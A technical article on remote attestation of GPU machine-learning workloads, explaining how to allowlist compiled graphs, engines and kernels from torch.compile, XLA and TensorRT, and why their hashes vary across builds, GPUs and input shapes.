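# Allowlisting Compiled Computation Graphs and GPU Kernels from torch.compile, XLA and TensorRT

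## What attestation measures, and why code made by a compiler is missing from it

Machine learning compilers translate a model, expressed as a series of operations on arrays of numbers, into code for a particular processor. The main ones for NVIDIA GPUs are PyTorch's torch.compile; XLA, which Google's JAX and TensorFlow use; and TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for running trained models quickly. All of them produce kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). They often do this on the machine that will run the model, while it starts up or after it begins serving requests. Anyone checking remotely what that machine executes must therefore account for code that did not exist when the vendor shipped the software.

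Attestation is the usual way to check what software a distant machine has loaded. The machine's hardware signs a report on that software, and a remote party, the verifier, checks the signature and the contents. The report consists mostly of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or data. A hash is a short value that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The verifier trusts the machine only if the report matches its allowlist, the set of hashes (or, in looser schemes, properties) that it accepts.

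A hospital might rent a server to run a language model over patient notes without letting the cloud provider read them. It requests a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the provider's software never holds, and an NVIDIA B200 GPU in confidential mode. Intel (2026) documents how to verify this setup. A client program collects a signed report from the CPU and another from the GPU, then sends both to Intel's verification service. That service checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service, which compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The hospital receives one signed token with a section for each processor. In Intel's sample token, the GPU entry contains the driver version (590.48.01), the card's firmware version (97.00.D9.00.35) and a field recording that the measurements matched. If the hospital is satisfied,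 it releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.

### What the two reports cover

The CPU's report describes how the virtual machine started. On Intel processors with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, one register (MRTD) holds the hash of the initial firmware, and a group of runtime registers holds measurements of the rest of the boot chain, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. Software inside the machine can add its own measurements to the last runtime register, RTMR[3]. For each addition, the CPU hashes the old value together with the new entry and stores the result, so later software can add to the record but cannot erase it.

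AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, measures less by default. Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Full Trust Alchemist* that a basic SEV-SNP report covers only the firmware, and that measured direct boot adds the operating system's kernel, the initial RAM disk and the boot parameters. Applications and containers that start after boot are not covered unless the virtual machine has its own mechanism to measure and report them.

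The GPU's report covers even less. NVIDIA publishes few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs the process on an H100 by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's drivers and tools. In its reconstruction, the report contains a block of metadata identifying the driver and firmware versions, and 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. The verifier uses the metadata to fetch two manifests of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the card). It compares the records with these values one by one, and the check fails if any record doesn't match.

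Despite their name, NVIDIA's "driver" measurements do not directly cover the driver, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of the VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, while the driver itself runs on the CPU. A forum reply is weak evidence, but a developer in the same thread had compiled and loaded a modified version of the driver module, and verification still passed. Google Cloud covers this gap with Secure Boot, which lets the virtual machine load only GPU drivers that the distribution has signed.

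GPU attestation does not measure the kernels that a model uses. In version 3.0, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields that the verifier can return for each GPU. They cover certificates, version strings, the hardware model, whether secure boot is on and debugging off, whether the report is fresh, and whether the measurements match the reference values. No field refers to a GPU kernel, a process or an AI model. NVIDIA publishes the reference values in advance for a given driver or VBIOS version, so the hash of a customer's freshly compiled kernel could not match any of them. The fields fit NVIDIA's stated purpose for GPU attestation, which is to prove that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

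The order of events also keeps kernels out of the attestation report. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a launch sequence in which programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing, may run only after attestation succeeds, so any kernel reaches the GPU after the hardware has signed its report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* calls the attestation handshake "typically a one-time startup event" and presents this as an advantage because requests then incur no extra delay. Repeating the handshake every hour would not help much, because the report would still have no field for a kernel.

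According to NVIDIA, command buffers and kernels cross the PCIe bus (the link between CPU and GPU) encrypted and signed. Gu and colleagues describe engines on the GPU that decrypt them into protected memory and check their integrity. A hostile cloud provider therefore cannot swap a kernel in transit, but the same protection applies to any kernel the virtual machine sends, approved or not. *WarpGuard* is a research system from NVIDIA and two universities that traces GPU programs as they run. Its paper (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) states that the GPU runtime does not check that the kernel it dispatches is the intended one.

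### What a hash of the container pins down

The container holds the framework, its libraries and the compiler. Adding its hash to RTMR[3] lets the verifier identify the exact compiler on the machine, as long as the program that computes the hash is itself part of the measured boot chain. The hash does not identify the code the compiler produced, because that code also depends on things outside the container.

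The machine code that runs also depends on the GPU. Kernels exist in a portable form, PTX, and as SASS, the machine code for one generation of GPU. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that PTX can be translated to SASS ahead of time or at launch. One container can therefore yield different machine code on an H100 and on a B200. When the translation happens at launch, the translator usually comes with the NVIDIA driver, which is outside the container.

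Autotuning makes the choice of kernel depend on timing, because the software times several implementations of an operation on the actual GPU and keeps the fastest. FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, does this for each input shape. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that CUDA's event timer can return negative durations in confidential mode, because NVIDIA restricts fine-grained timers to close a side channel. They conclude that nobody can trust an autotuner's choice under those conditions. NVIDIA describes a fix that reads the GPU's global timer instead. A verifier's reference list recorded on an ordinary machine may therefore name different kernels from those the same software picks in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid also report a difference that does not depend on timing. Confidential mode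 blocks multicast between GPUs, so the software uses another code path in place of one FlashInfer kernel that combines communication with normalisation.

If the software chooses or compiles a kernel for each input shape (the dimensions of the arrays), a prompt of unusual length can bring in code that no earlier request needed, long after the verifier has read the attestation report. Compile caches store compiler output or tuning choices from earlier runs, often on a disk outside the container image. A later run that finds a match loads the stored result, so the GPU may execute code that this container's compiler did not generate.

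### When pinning the compiler is enough

A verifier does not always need to know the compiler's output. If it trusts the compiler to translate correctly and has approved everything the compiler reads, including the model, it can accept any resulting kernel, on any GPU and with any tuning choice, even though the kernel's hash varies. This argument is untested, and it depends on three conditions. The measurements must cover the compiler's inputs as well as the compiler. The cache must start empty or hold only what the same approved compiler wrote from approved inputs. Nothing else inside the virtual machine may be able to change a kernel between the compiler and the GPU.

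The hospital can plausibly meet these conditions if it builds the virtual machine image itself and is concerned only about attacks by the cloud provider. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protecting application code from alteration by the host as a goal of NVIDIA's design. For such a hospital, doing more than measuring the image and container and clearing the cache may not be worthwhile.

The last condition is the least certain to hold. Until launch, a kernel sits in the CPU's memory as ordinary data. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds a memory bug in the host program can patch the kernel there without changing the CPU program's control flow. They add that NVIDIA's GPU memory has no execute-permission bit, so the GPU can run writable data as code. Their example is a robot that takes in sensor data from a hostile environment. A model server that parses requests from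 strangers seems to be similarly exposed.

The argument fails when the operator is the one in doubt, as when a customer buys answers from somebody else's model or a regulator wants to confirm what a developer has declared. Whoever administers the virtual machine can start more programs after boot. Its contents can also change without bad intent. Galanou and colleagues describe clusters managed by Kubernetes, the common system for managing containers, where automatic hooks can inject extra containers or alter a deployment without its owner's knowledge.

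### Three threats that need different checks

A verifier who also examines the compiler's output has to decide which kinds of failure to guard against, because a check that stops one kind can pass while another is happening.

A verifier can detect tampering with an artifact, meaning anything the compiler has written out, such as a cache entry, a kernel, or an engine (the serialised plan that TensorRT builds for one model and one kind of GPU), by comparing its hash with a reference hash from a trusted build. The artifact should be hashed as late as possible, since a file that was intact on disk may change before the GPU receives it. The reference build must match the target in GPU type, versions and tuning choices, or legitimate differences will look like tampering. Tracing execution can't replace the hash because, as Lindenmeier and colleagues explain, a careful attacker can change a kernel's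 instructions without changing its branches, so every recorded path still looks legitimate. They credit an earlier system, SAGE, with computing a hash of the kernel inside the GPU before the kernel runs.

A load-time hash can miss attacks that happen while a kernel runs. In an attack by Guo and colleagues, an oversized input overflows an array in an unmodified kernel, overwrites a return address and redirects the GPU to instructions the attacker chose. The kernel's hash remains correct throughout. Recording kernels as they load, which a later section covers, does not stop this attack.

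An operator can also run a different model or workload from the declared one without altering any kernel. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe an attacker who replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another legitimate model from the same software package, which reports no obstacle on most inputs. Every kernel involved is on the allowlist. Their remedy ties each place in the CPU program that launches a kernel to the kernels allowed there and to the permitted number and grouping of threads, because changing the thread settings can silently change the computation.

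Large models add a further difficulty, though this argument again rests on reasoning. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can use identical kernels, and one matrix-multiplication kernel may serve many architectures. A verifier who wants to know which model ran therefore needs a measurement of the weights, a description of the expected computation graph (the model's operations and the arrays that pass between them), and some evidence that connects both to the kernels that the GPU executed. The verifier also needs to know that nothing else ran alongside the model. NVIDIA's pass-through arrangement helps a little with this because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur specify, only the driver in the assigned virtual machine has access to the GPU, so the verifier has one machine to search.

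Even when the operator is honest and the bytes are intact, the compiler may produce a kernel that does not compute what the graph specifies, perhaps because an optimisation dropped a conversion between number formats. Comparing hashes cannot detect this fault. A verifier who builds a reference copy with the same compiler will reproduce the same fault and the same hash, so the faulty kernel will pass the allowlist check every time. The same problem arises if somebody sabotaged the compiler before the verifier approved it.

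Countering this threat requires comparing what the compiled model computes with what the original model computes. An equivalence check tries to prove that two graphs, such as those before and after an optimisation, compute the same function. A weaker test runs the compiled model and a slow, simple implementation on the same inputs and compares the results, which can expose an error but cannot rule one out. With either method, the verifier has to decide how much numerical difference to tolerate, because legitimate optimisations reorder floating-point arithmetic and change the last digits. Pinning the compiler gives no protection here, because the argument for pinning assumes that the compiler is correct.

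## Choosing which compiler output to measure

A machine learning compiler rewrites a model several times before the GPU can run it. Each step of this process, called lowering, produces an artifact that a verifier could hash. Early artifacts still resemble the model and vary little between machines. Later ones are closer to the instructions the GPU executes, but they depend on the type of GPU and may not exist until a request arrives. XLA, torch.compile and TensorRT divide the work differently, so a verifier needs to know what each compiler outputs and when.

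### XLA: from a graph to a list of steps

OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, prints the intermediate forms of a small JAX function. The example in OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* multiplies two matrices, scales the product by an eighth and flips its sign:

```
def f(a, b):
    return -((a @ b) * 0.125)
```

`a` is a 1024 × 512 matrix of 8-bit integers. `b` is a 512 × 2048 matrix in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with the range of 32-bit floats but far less precision.

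When a program first calls the function, JAX records the operations inside it and passes them to XLA as StableHLO, a set of about 100 operations in which every array has a fixed shape. For this function the StableHLO amounts to a type conversion, a matrix product, a multiplication by a constant and a negation. XLA then restates the program in HLO, its own graph language. With shorter names and some notation left out, the HLO looks like this:

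```
a       = s8[1024,512]     parameter(0)
a_conv  = bf16[1024,512]   convert(a)
b       = bf16[512,2048]   parameter(1)
prod    = bf16[1024,2048]  dot(a_conv, b)
eighth  = bf16[1024,2048]  broadcast(0.125)
scaled  = bf16[1024,2048]  multiply(prod, eighth)
result  = bf16[1024,2048]  negate(scaled)
```

Each line is one node of the computation graph, with its number format and shape. Anyone who knows the Python function can check the listing against it. The only unexpected line is the conversion of `a`, which JAX added because a matrix product needs both inputs in the same number format.

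The listing contains the constant 0.125 but no entries from either matrix. If `b` held a model's weights and the program passed them in as an argument, as JAX programs usually do, the HLO would record only their shape and format. Two models with the same architecture but different weights would then produce the same HLO. If the program instead built the weights in as constants, the HLO would contain them.

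Nothing in the listing refers to a GPU. According to OpenXLA's *From HLO to Thunks*, HLO at this stage contains none of XLA's internal operations, and XLA ignores any information about the memory layout of arrays.

XLA then runs a long series of optimisation passes. If the model spans several GPUs, an early pass divides the graph among them and adds the communication steps. Later passes simplify the graph, choose a memory layout for each array, and replace some operations with calls to NVIDIA's libraries. XLA also does autotuning during these passes.

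OpenXLA considers fusion, which combines several operations into a single kernel, the most important optimisation. Without it, each operation would write its result to the GPU's main memory and the next would read it back, which is slow. Inside a fusion, intermediate results stay in registers or in the small, fast memory on the chip. XLA always compiles a fusion to exactly one kernel, so a verifier can match each fused piece of the graph to one piece of GPU code.

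XLA fuses the whole example function into one kernel. OpenXLA printed the optimised version for much smaller matrices (3 × 2 and 2 × 3), so the shapes differ from those above. Abridged in the same way, it reads:

```
fused(a, b):
  a_conv  = bf16[3,2]  convert(a)
  prod    = bf16[3,3]  dot(a_conv, b)
  prod32  = f32[3,3]   convert(prod)
  eighth  = f32[3,3]   convert(broadcast(0.125))
  scaled  = f32[3,3]   multiply(prod32, eighth)
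  negated = f32[3,3]   negate(scaled)
  result  = bf16[3,3]  convert(negated)

main(a, b):
  result  = bf16[3,3]  fusion(a, b), calls=fused
            (kernel generator: Triton; all three block sizes: 64)
```

The original program does the scaling and the negation in bfloat16, whereas the optimised one does both in 32-bit arithmetic and converts the result back. The change should be harmless here, since multiplying by an eighth only shifts the exponent and negation only flips the sign. With a different constant, the last digits could differ. A verifier comparing the two listings would have to decide whether to allow such a change.

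The last line summarizes the settings for Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels. XLA uses Triton for fusions that contain matrix products, and the block sizes determine how the kernel tiles the matrices.

The optimised HLO is therefore still readable, but it is specific to one type of GPU. XLA picks some memory layouts to suit a particular GPU generation, OpenXLA describes a cost model that guides fusion, and autotuning finds the tile sizes. Autotuning may also assign a matrix product to a library such as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library, instead of a Triton kernel. XLA then generates no kernel for that step, so a verifier who hashes only generated code will miss it. A hash of the container covers the library file but cannot show which of its kernels ran.

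An optimised graph does not fully determine the order of operations, so XLA chooses an order that should keep peak memory use low. It assigns each array a slice of memory and converts the graph into a sequence of thunks. A thunk is a unit of work for the runtime, such as a kernel launch, a library call, a loop or an exchange of data between GPUs. The example contains a single fusion, so its thunk sequence should be one kernel launch. For larger programs, XLA may merge a run of thunks into a command buffer, which the GPU records the first time and replays afterwards.

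The final product is an executable. On an NVIDIA GPU, according to OpenXLA, it holds the kernels as PTX, the thunk sequence, the memory plan and sometimes a copy of the optimised HLO. If the executable contains only PTX, its hash does not cover the machine code the GPU runs, because the PTX must still be translated. OpenXLA's two documents describe the runtime differently. In the architecture overview, XLA compiles the sequence of steps into a CPU program instead of keeping a list of thunks. A verifier would therefore have to check what its own version of XLA writes.

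All of these stages can be inspected. OpenXLA's *Dump HLO Computations* lists flags that save the HLO before and after optimisation, or after every pass. Intel shows the same flags producing a text file of the thunk sequence for its own GPUs. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* documents the `hlo-opt` tool, which can also print the PTX without access to the target GPU. The user gives it a file describing the GPU (the example for an A100 includes clock rate, cache size and memory bandwidth) and either turns autotuning off or supplies saved tuning results. A verifier could therefore use an ordinary server to examine the code intended for an H100.

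JAX normally lowers and compiles a function the first time a program calls it with inputs of a given shape. A developer can also ask JAX to do this beforehand, without running the function.

### torch.compile: graphs with conditions attached

torch.compile has a harder job at the start, because PyTorch programs are ordinary Python and can do anything Python can. Its front end, Dynamo, reads the function's bytecode (the instructions that the Python interpreter executes) and collects the tensor operations into a graph. PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) lists two further outputs. One is replacement bytecode for whatever Python remains, and the other is a set of guards.

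Guards are the conditions under which PyTorch may reuse a compiled graph. *(beta) Using TORCH_LOGS python API with torch.compile* (Lazos, 2024) shows the guards for a function that adds two 2 × 2 matrices and then adds 2. PyTorch may reuse the graph only if the inputs are separate 32-bit tensors on GPU 0 with the same shape and memory layout as before. Other guards cover global settings, including whether PyTorch is recording gradients and how many CPU threads it uses (eight in this log). Checking all the guards took about 11 microseconds.

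If the guards of every existing version fail, PyTorch traces the function again and compiles a new version. In PyTorch's example, calling a function with a 4 × 4 matrix after a 3 × 3 one triggers a recompilation. After a shape mismatch, PyTorch by default tries to compile a version that accepts varying sizes. One Python function can therefore have several graphs, and which ones exist depends on the inputs the server has received.

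This complicates hashing the graph. A hash without the guards would not cover the conditions under which PyTorch runs the graph, but a hash with all of them would depend on details such as the number of CPU threads. Including only the guards on number formats and shapes might be a sensible compromise, though nobody appears to have tried it.

Dynamo also ends a graph when it reaches code it cannot trace, such as a call that saves a tensor to disk or an `if` that depends on the data. This is called a graph break. PyTorch runs the unsupported code in normal Python and then starts a new graph. Hashes of the graphs before and after a file write therefore do not cover the write itself, though the container hash covers that code if the image includes the Python source.

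After capture, PyTorch passes the graph to TorchInductor, which fuses operations and writes kernels in Triton. A developer can watch this happen. The documentation of Torch-Spyre, a third-party back end for PyTorch, names the debug files for each stage. They include the captured graph, the graph after TorchInductor's changes, the program before and after fusion, and the final generated code. In Lazos's log, TorchInductor has fused both additions into one kernel. Its core, slightly simplified, is:

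```
tmp0 = load(in_ptr0 + x0)
tmp1 = load(in_ptr1 + x0)
tmp2 = tmp0 + tmp1
tmp4 = tmp2 + 2.0
store(out_ptr0 + x0, tmp4)
```

This is easy to read, but the text around it makes it a poor candidate for hashing. TorchInductor writes the GPU's properties into the kernel source, in this case 58 multiprocessors and compute capability 8.9 (NVIDIA's number for a GPU generation), so the same two additions would produce different source text on another GPU. A comment beside the kernel also contains a file path with the user account name.

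The source also doesn't fix the block size, which sets how many elements each group of threads handles. This parameter gets its value only when Triton compiles the kernel, and the log shows autotuning enabled for kernels of this kind, so one approved source file could produce several GPU binaries.

The source is compiled to PTX and then to a GPU binary, which PyTorch stores as a `.cubin` file. Triton has settings that print two of the forms between source and PTX, according to a reply in *How can I dump the prims IR, triton code, and ptx code* on PyTorch's developer forum. Matrix products may skip this path. In *Where is bmm source code?* on PyTorch's general forum, a user could not find a generated kernel for one, and the person who replied suspected that PyTorch had sent it to cuBLAS. XLA sends some matrix products there too.

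All of this happens during the first call to the function. In Lazos's log, tracing took about 30 milliseconds and TorchInductor took about one second.

PyTorch also offers a route that finishes before launch. The developer captures the model with `torch.export`, which, as PyTorch explains in its tutorial, follows a stricter specification for the graph, and a tool called AOTInductor compiles the result into a package. PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025) sets out the contents. The package is a zip file that contains:

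- the model's graph as JSON;
- C++ code that launches the kernels, along with the library compiled from it;
- the kernels as `.cubin` files, in a separate folder for each combination of model and GPU type (such as A100 and H100);
- the weights, with each tensor in its own file.

This layout is convenient for a verifier because the graph, the GPU code and the weights each get their own hash before the machine starts serving. The archive also includes an identifying hash meant for verification, but the verifier should still compute its own, since anyone who can alter the archive could presumably alter that hash too.

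### TensorRT: a single opaque file

TensorRT does most of its work before deployment. The developer usually exports the model to ONNX, a common model file format, and TensorRT's parser converts it into a network definition, TensorRT's version of the computation graph. TensorRT's builder then uses the network definition and a configuration from the developer to produce the engine.

According to NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities*, the builder removes unnecessary computations, combines operations and then considers several implementations of each layer, called tactics. It times them on the GPU and looks for the combination with the lowest total time, including the time spent converting data between formats, which can take minutes. NVIDIA warns that running other work on the GPU during the build distorts the timings.

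The builder then saves the engine as a serialised file called a plan. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, the file contains almost all of the model's weights. A newer edition of the guide also lists the model's graph, the compiled tactics and pointers to any plugins (custom operations added by the developer). One hash of the file can thus cover the architecture, almost all of the weights and much of the GPU code.

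A hash of a TensorRT engine file does not always show which weights the model ends up using. A developer can build an engine whose weights the application can replace later, and the contents list of NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics* includes engines stripped of their weights. An engine may also rely on code outside the file. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* describes engines that work across TensorRT versions only if the application can load a matching runtime library, which the verifier would also have to measure.

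The compiled kernels inside a TensorRT engine also tie it to GPUs of the same compute capability, according to a 2023 NVIDIA post. The default guarantee in *How TensorRT Works* is narrower, covering only the same GPU model, TensorRT version, operating system and CPU architecture. An operator with three kinds of GPU should therefore expect to allowlist at least three engines for one model.

Varying input shapes cause less trouble with TensorRT than with torch.compile. The developer gives TensorRT one or more ranges of shapes, and for each range the builder picks kernels that work for every shape in it. The engine already contains these choices when the verifier hashes it, so a prompt of unusual length should not introduce a new kernel.

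The drawback is that a reviewer cannot read the operations from an engine as they could from HLO. NVIDIA's *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, written for the related product TensorRT-RTX, warns that it may be possible to reverse-engineer a model from its engine file, but routine review can hardly rely on that. Opening an unfamiliar engine is also dangerous. NVIDIA compares loading one from an untrusted source to running untrusted native code on both the GPU and the CPU, with no sandbox, so the verifier should check the hash before the application loads the file.

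TensorRT-RTX, NVIDIA's version for desktop applications, also produces a file called an engine, but this file does not contain kernels compiled for a particular GPU. NVIDIA's *Understanding TensorRT for RTX* describes two phases. The developer first builds an engine that works on many RTX GPUs, which typically takes 20 to 30 seconds and does not need a GPU. When the application runs its first inference on the user's machine, TensorRT-RTX chooses the kernels and compiles them for that GPU, usually in under five seconds.

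Compilation may continue after that. NVIDIA advertises a feature that, while an application runs, compiles faster kernels for the input shapes it encounters and swaps them in. PyTorch's *Runtime Settings (TensorRT-RTX)* lists "lazy", "eager" and "none" as the options for when this happens. Choosing "none" presumably stops the swapping, but TensorRT-RTX would still compile its initial kernels on the user's machine. A correct hash for a TensorRT-RTX engine therefore identifies the model's plan but not the GPU code that runs.

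### High or low

The table lists the main candidates. "High" artifacts are close to the model as its developer wrote it, and "low" ones are close to the machine code.

| Artifact | Readable? | Contains weights? | Tied to GPU type? | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableHLO, or HLO before optimisation | Yes | Usually not | No | At the first call, or earlier on request |
| HLO after optimisation | Yes | Usually not | Yes | At the first call, or earlier on request |
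| XLA executable (thunks and PTX) | Partly | Usually not | Yes | At the first call, or earlier on request |
| torch.compile graph with guards | Yes | Usually not | Graph no, guards partly | During the run, and again when guards fail |
| torch.compile kernel source | Yes | No | Yes | During the run |
| Exported PyTorch graph | Yes | No (separate files) | No | Before launch |
| PyTorch GPU binaries (`.cubin`) | No | No | Yes | Before launch with AOTInductor, otherwise during the run |
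| ONNX file for TensorRT | Yes, with tools | Usually | No | Before launch |
| TensorRT engine | No | Almost all, unless stripped | Yes | Usually before launch |
| TensorRT-RTX engine | No | Probably | No, works on many RTX GPUs | Before launch |
| TensorRT-RTX kernels | No | No | Yes | Only during the run |

The main reason to measure the graph before optimisation is stability. Its hash should be the same on an H100 and a B200, and a driver update should not change it. The allowlist stays short, and a reviewer can read each entry before approving it. A verifier can also ignore the weights, so that retraining a model does not change its hash. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* describes how Torch-TensorRT, which lets PyTorch use TensorRT, sets every weight to zero before hashing a piece of the graph, so that models differing only in their weights share a hash. Torch-TensorRT uses the hash to look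 up stored engines, but the same method would suit a verifier.

Measuring a high-level compiler output leaves everything below it unchecked, so the verifier still depends on the conditions under which pinning the compiler is enough.

Hashing the final GPU binary catches a changed instruction, whichever earlier stage introduced it. But the allowlist grows with every GPU type and, with torch.compile, potentially with every new shape and tuning choice. The entries are also hard to review, because the hash of a kernel that adds two tensors does not show which model the kernel belongs to.

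Optimised HLO sits between these and is a poor target for a plain hash. It varies with the GPU and with autotuning, as low-level artifacts do, and hashing it leaves the later code generation unchecked. It is probably more useful to read, because it is the last XLA stage in which a person can still recognise the model. Each fusion becomes one kernel, so the HLO also shows which operations each generated kernel should perform.

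A compiled file that exists before launch can go into the virtual machine's image or container, where the existing attestation process can cover it. If an artifact appears during the run, trusted software inside the machine has to notice it, hash it and report it before the GPU uses it. This is a reason to prefer AOTInductor packages and ordinary TensorRT engines over default torch.compile and TensorRT-RTX, even where the first two run more slowly or take more work to build.

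The choice also depends on the threat. Measuring low-level output is better for detecting tampering, while measuring high-level output and hashing the weights is better for detecting an operator who runs a different model. A verifier concerned about both threats needs both measurements, plus evidence that the low-level output was compiled from the high-level one. AOTInductor's package is the most convenient source for the pair because it holds the exported graph, the binaries and the weights, although nothing in the format proves that the binaries came from that graph.

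## Why the same model gives different hashes

An allowlist of compiler output is useful only if an honest build produces a hash the verifier has seen before. Machine learning compilers often produce different files for different people using the same model and software, and can do so even when one person compiles the model twice on the same machine. A verifier who sees an unfamiliar hash then has to work out whether somebody altered the code or the compiler's output varied on its own.

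It helps to keep the artifacts from every stage and compare two builds in order, from the graph before optimisation to the GPU binary. The first stage where they differ usually points to the cause.

### Timing noise

During compilation, XLA's autotuner times several candidate kernels on the GPU and picks the fastest. The candidates come from cuBLAS, cuDNN (NVIDIA's library of neural network operations), Triton and XLA's own code generators. According to OpenXLA, the timings are on the scale of microseconds, so small disturbances can change which kernel is chosen. For example, the GPU may be running hot, its clock speed may shift, or the operating system may schedule another task during a measurement. Compiling the same HLO graph twice can therefore produce different kernels.

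TensorRT can also build different engines from the same model. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* states that when two implementations take about the same time, system noise can determine which one the builder picks, so engines from separate builds typically don't give bit-identical results. A reply to orong13 in the NVIDIA forum thread *TensorRT ICudaEngine serialization size is different for the same uff file INetworkDefinition* adds that the processor, operating system, system load and free memory can also influence a build. In *Deterministic TensorRT optimization*, domagoj.krivosic reported building an engine twice in a row from one model with the same arguments and getting files of different sizes, though with the old version 5.1.2.

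Rebuilding can also change the speed. In *Run to run variation with TensorRT*, a user of version 8.4.1 found that throughput varied by less than 1% when the same engine ran repeatedly, but by up to 3% when the engine was rebuilt each time. A reply attributed this to TensorRT choosing between two number formats with close timings. Version 11.0 removed that choice by requiring the model to specify the format of every array. TensorRT still tunes memory layouts, so the kernels can still differ between builds.

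Timing noise can change which of two candidates measures faster if their speeds are close, and how close they must be depends on the kernel. *KernelBrain* (2026), a paper on a system that searches for faster GPU kernels, compared the 90th percentile of a kernel's running times within a benchmark with the median. The gap was 0.2% for a softmax over a very large array and 7.7% for a small normalisation kernel, whose slowest 1% of runs took at least 25% longer than the median. Averaging many runs reduces the noise, but an autotuner that runs while a user waits has to keep its trials short.

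The number of candidates can be large. In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) wrote one Triton kernel for flash attention, a fast way to compute a language model's attention layers, and tuned it separately for NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI250. By tuning only for problem sizes that are powers of two, they cut 790,000 possible parameter values to 768 per GPU type. Tuning still took 24.1 hours on each platform, about 80% of it spent compiling.

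Ringlein and colleagues then examined the code for a single case, the attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a batch of 64 and sequences of 2,048 tokens. The autotuner had tried 450 configurations, whereas a widely used hand-written library offered 30 suitable templates. The Triton versions also varied more in the instructions they used. The researchers could not tell from the instruction counts why the autotuner chose the winner, so a reviewer probably couldn't predict the choice by reading the code. They did not count how many of the 450 ran almost equally fast, which a verifier needs to know.

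Ringlein and colleagues found autotuning on only 7 of the 57 Triton kernels in vLLM, a popular server for language models, and on none of the 13 in SGLang, a rival server. Kernels from torch.compile are more likely to be autotuned, because TorchInductor adds the autotuning instructions itself. When the study appeared, Triton's built-in autotuner kept its results only inside the running process, so every restart repeated the timing and could pick a different configuration.

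The difference may not show in the source code. drisspg (2025) investigated FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that generates attention kernels, and forced the autotuner to pick configurations at random. Some gradients then changed between runs, even though the generated code was identical and the main attention kernel had the same configuration each time. The changes came from a small kernel that prepares a sum for the main one. Restricting that kernel to one configuration, together with a bug fix, made the results match again. This fits the earlier point that one source file can yield several GPU binaries.

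Timing noise should thus leave the graph before optimisation unchanged but alter a few GPU binaries, perhaps different ones on each attempt. With XLA, the verifier can check the optimised HLO for a changed kernel generator or tile sizes. With TensorRT, the hash of the whole engine file changes, and the verifier can locate the change only in the build log, which records the tactic chosen for each layer.

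### Code written for one GPU

Hardware differences are easier to predict. NVIDIA defines a `.cubin` file as machine code for a single GPU architecture, so an H100 and a B200 cannot share one. The program itself also changes with the GPU. For matrix products, torch.compile chooses tile sizes, instruction shapes and whether to use a kind of asynchronous memory transfer introduced with the H100's generation, according to PyTorch. The H100 and the B200 also have different instructions for multiplying matrix blocks.

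Using the same tuning settings on every GPU would shorten the allowlist, but few operators would accept the loss of speed. When Ringlein and colleagues ran the A100 with settings tuned for the MI250, its speed fell in the worst case to 7% of what tuning for the A100 achieved. Some settings didn't work on the other GPU at all.

Two cards of the same generation can also produce different hashes. For example, TorchInductor writes the GPU's number of multiprocessors into the kernel source, and a cut-down version of a GPU has fewer of them. With TensorRT, even developers with identical cards could get different kernels. NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* advises developers who will run several streams at once to limit the computing resources available during the build, and two developers could follow that advice differently.

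The hash can stay the same while the machine code changes. A fatbin file can hold one kernel in several forms, including PTX and binaries for several architectures, and the GPU runtime selects the form that suits the card. The file's hash is the same on every machine, even where the driver has to compile the PTX because the file has no binary for the card.

The verifier can recognise a hardware difference by checking the hardware model in the GPU's attestation token, and can keep a separate allowlist for each model. The unoptimised graph should be the same in every list. If two machines with the same GPU model produce different binaries, the verifier should look for another cause.

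### Input shapes

If an array's dimensions are fixed at compile time, the compiler can choose tile sizes that divide them evenly, but if the dimensions may vary, it can't assume an even fit. Drisspg describes this effect in FlexAttention, where compiling for fixed and variable shapes can produce different kernels and different rounding, even for inputs of the same size.

Libraries also choose kernels by shape. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that cuBLAS picks a kernel from the dimensions of the problem, using a cost model that NVIDIA does not publish. One of these dimensions often depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, so a busy server may run different cuBLAS kernels from an idle one with the same model loaded. Triton's autotuner measures again for each new shape, so shape and timing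 noise can both affect the configuration it picks. If a server tunes a kernel separately for ten shapes, the verifier may have to deal with ten sets of near-ties for that kernel.

When a new input shape causes unfamiliar hashes, they appear with the first request of an unusual length. With XLA, even the unoptimised HLO changes, because it records the dimensions of every array. torch.compile adds a new version of the graph, with guards that describe the new shape. A verifier can test whether shape is the cause by sending a request of the same length to a reference machine, though the autotuner there may choose a different candidate.

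Ringlein and colleagues adopted their powers-of-two rule to save tuning time, but it would also help here. A request with 450 tokens gets the settings chosen for 512, so many lengths share a configuration.

### Compiler, library and driver versions

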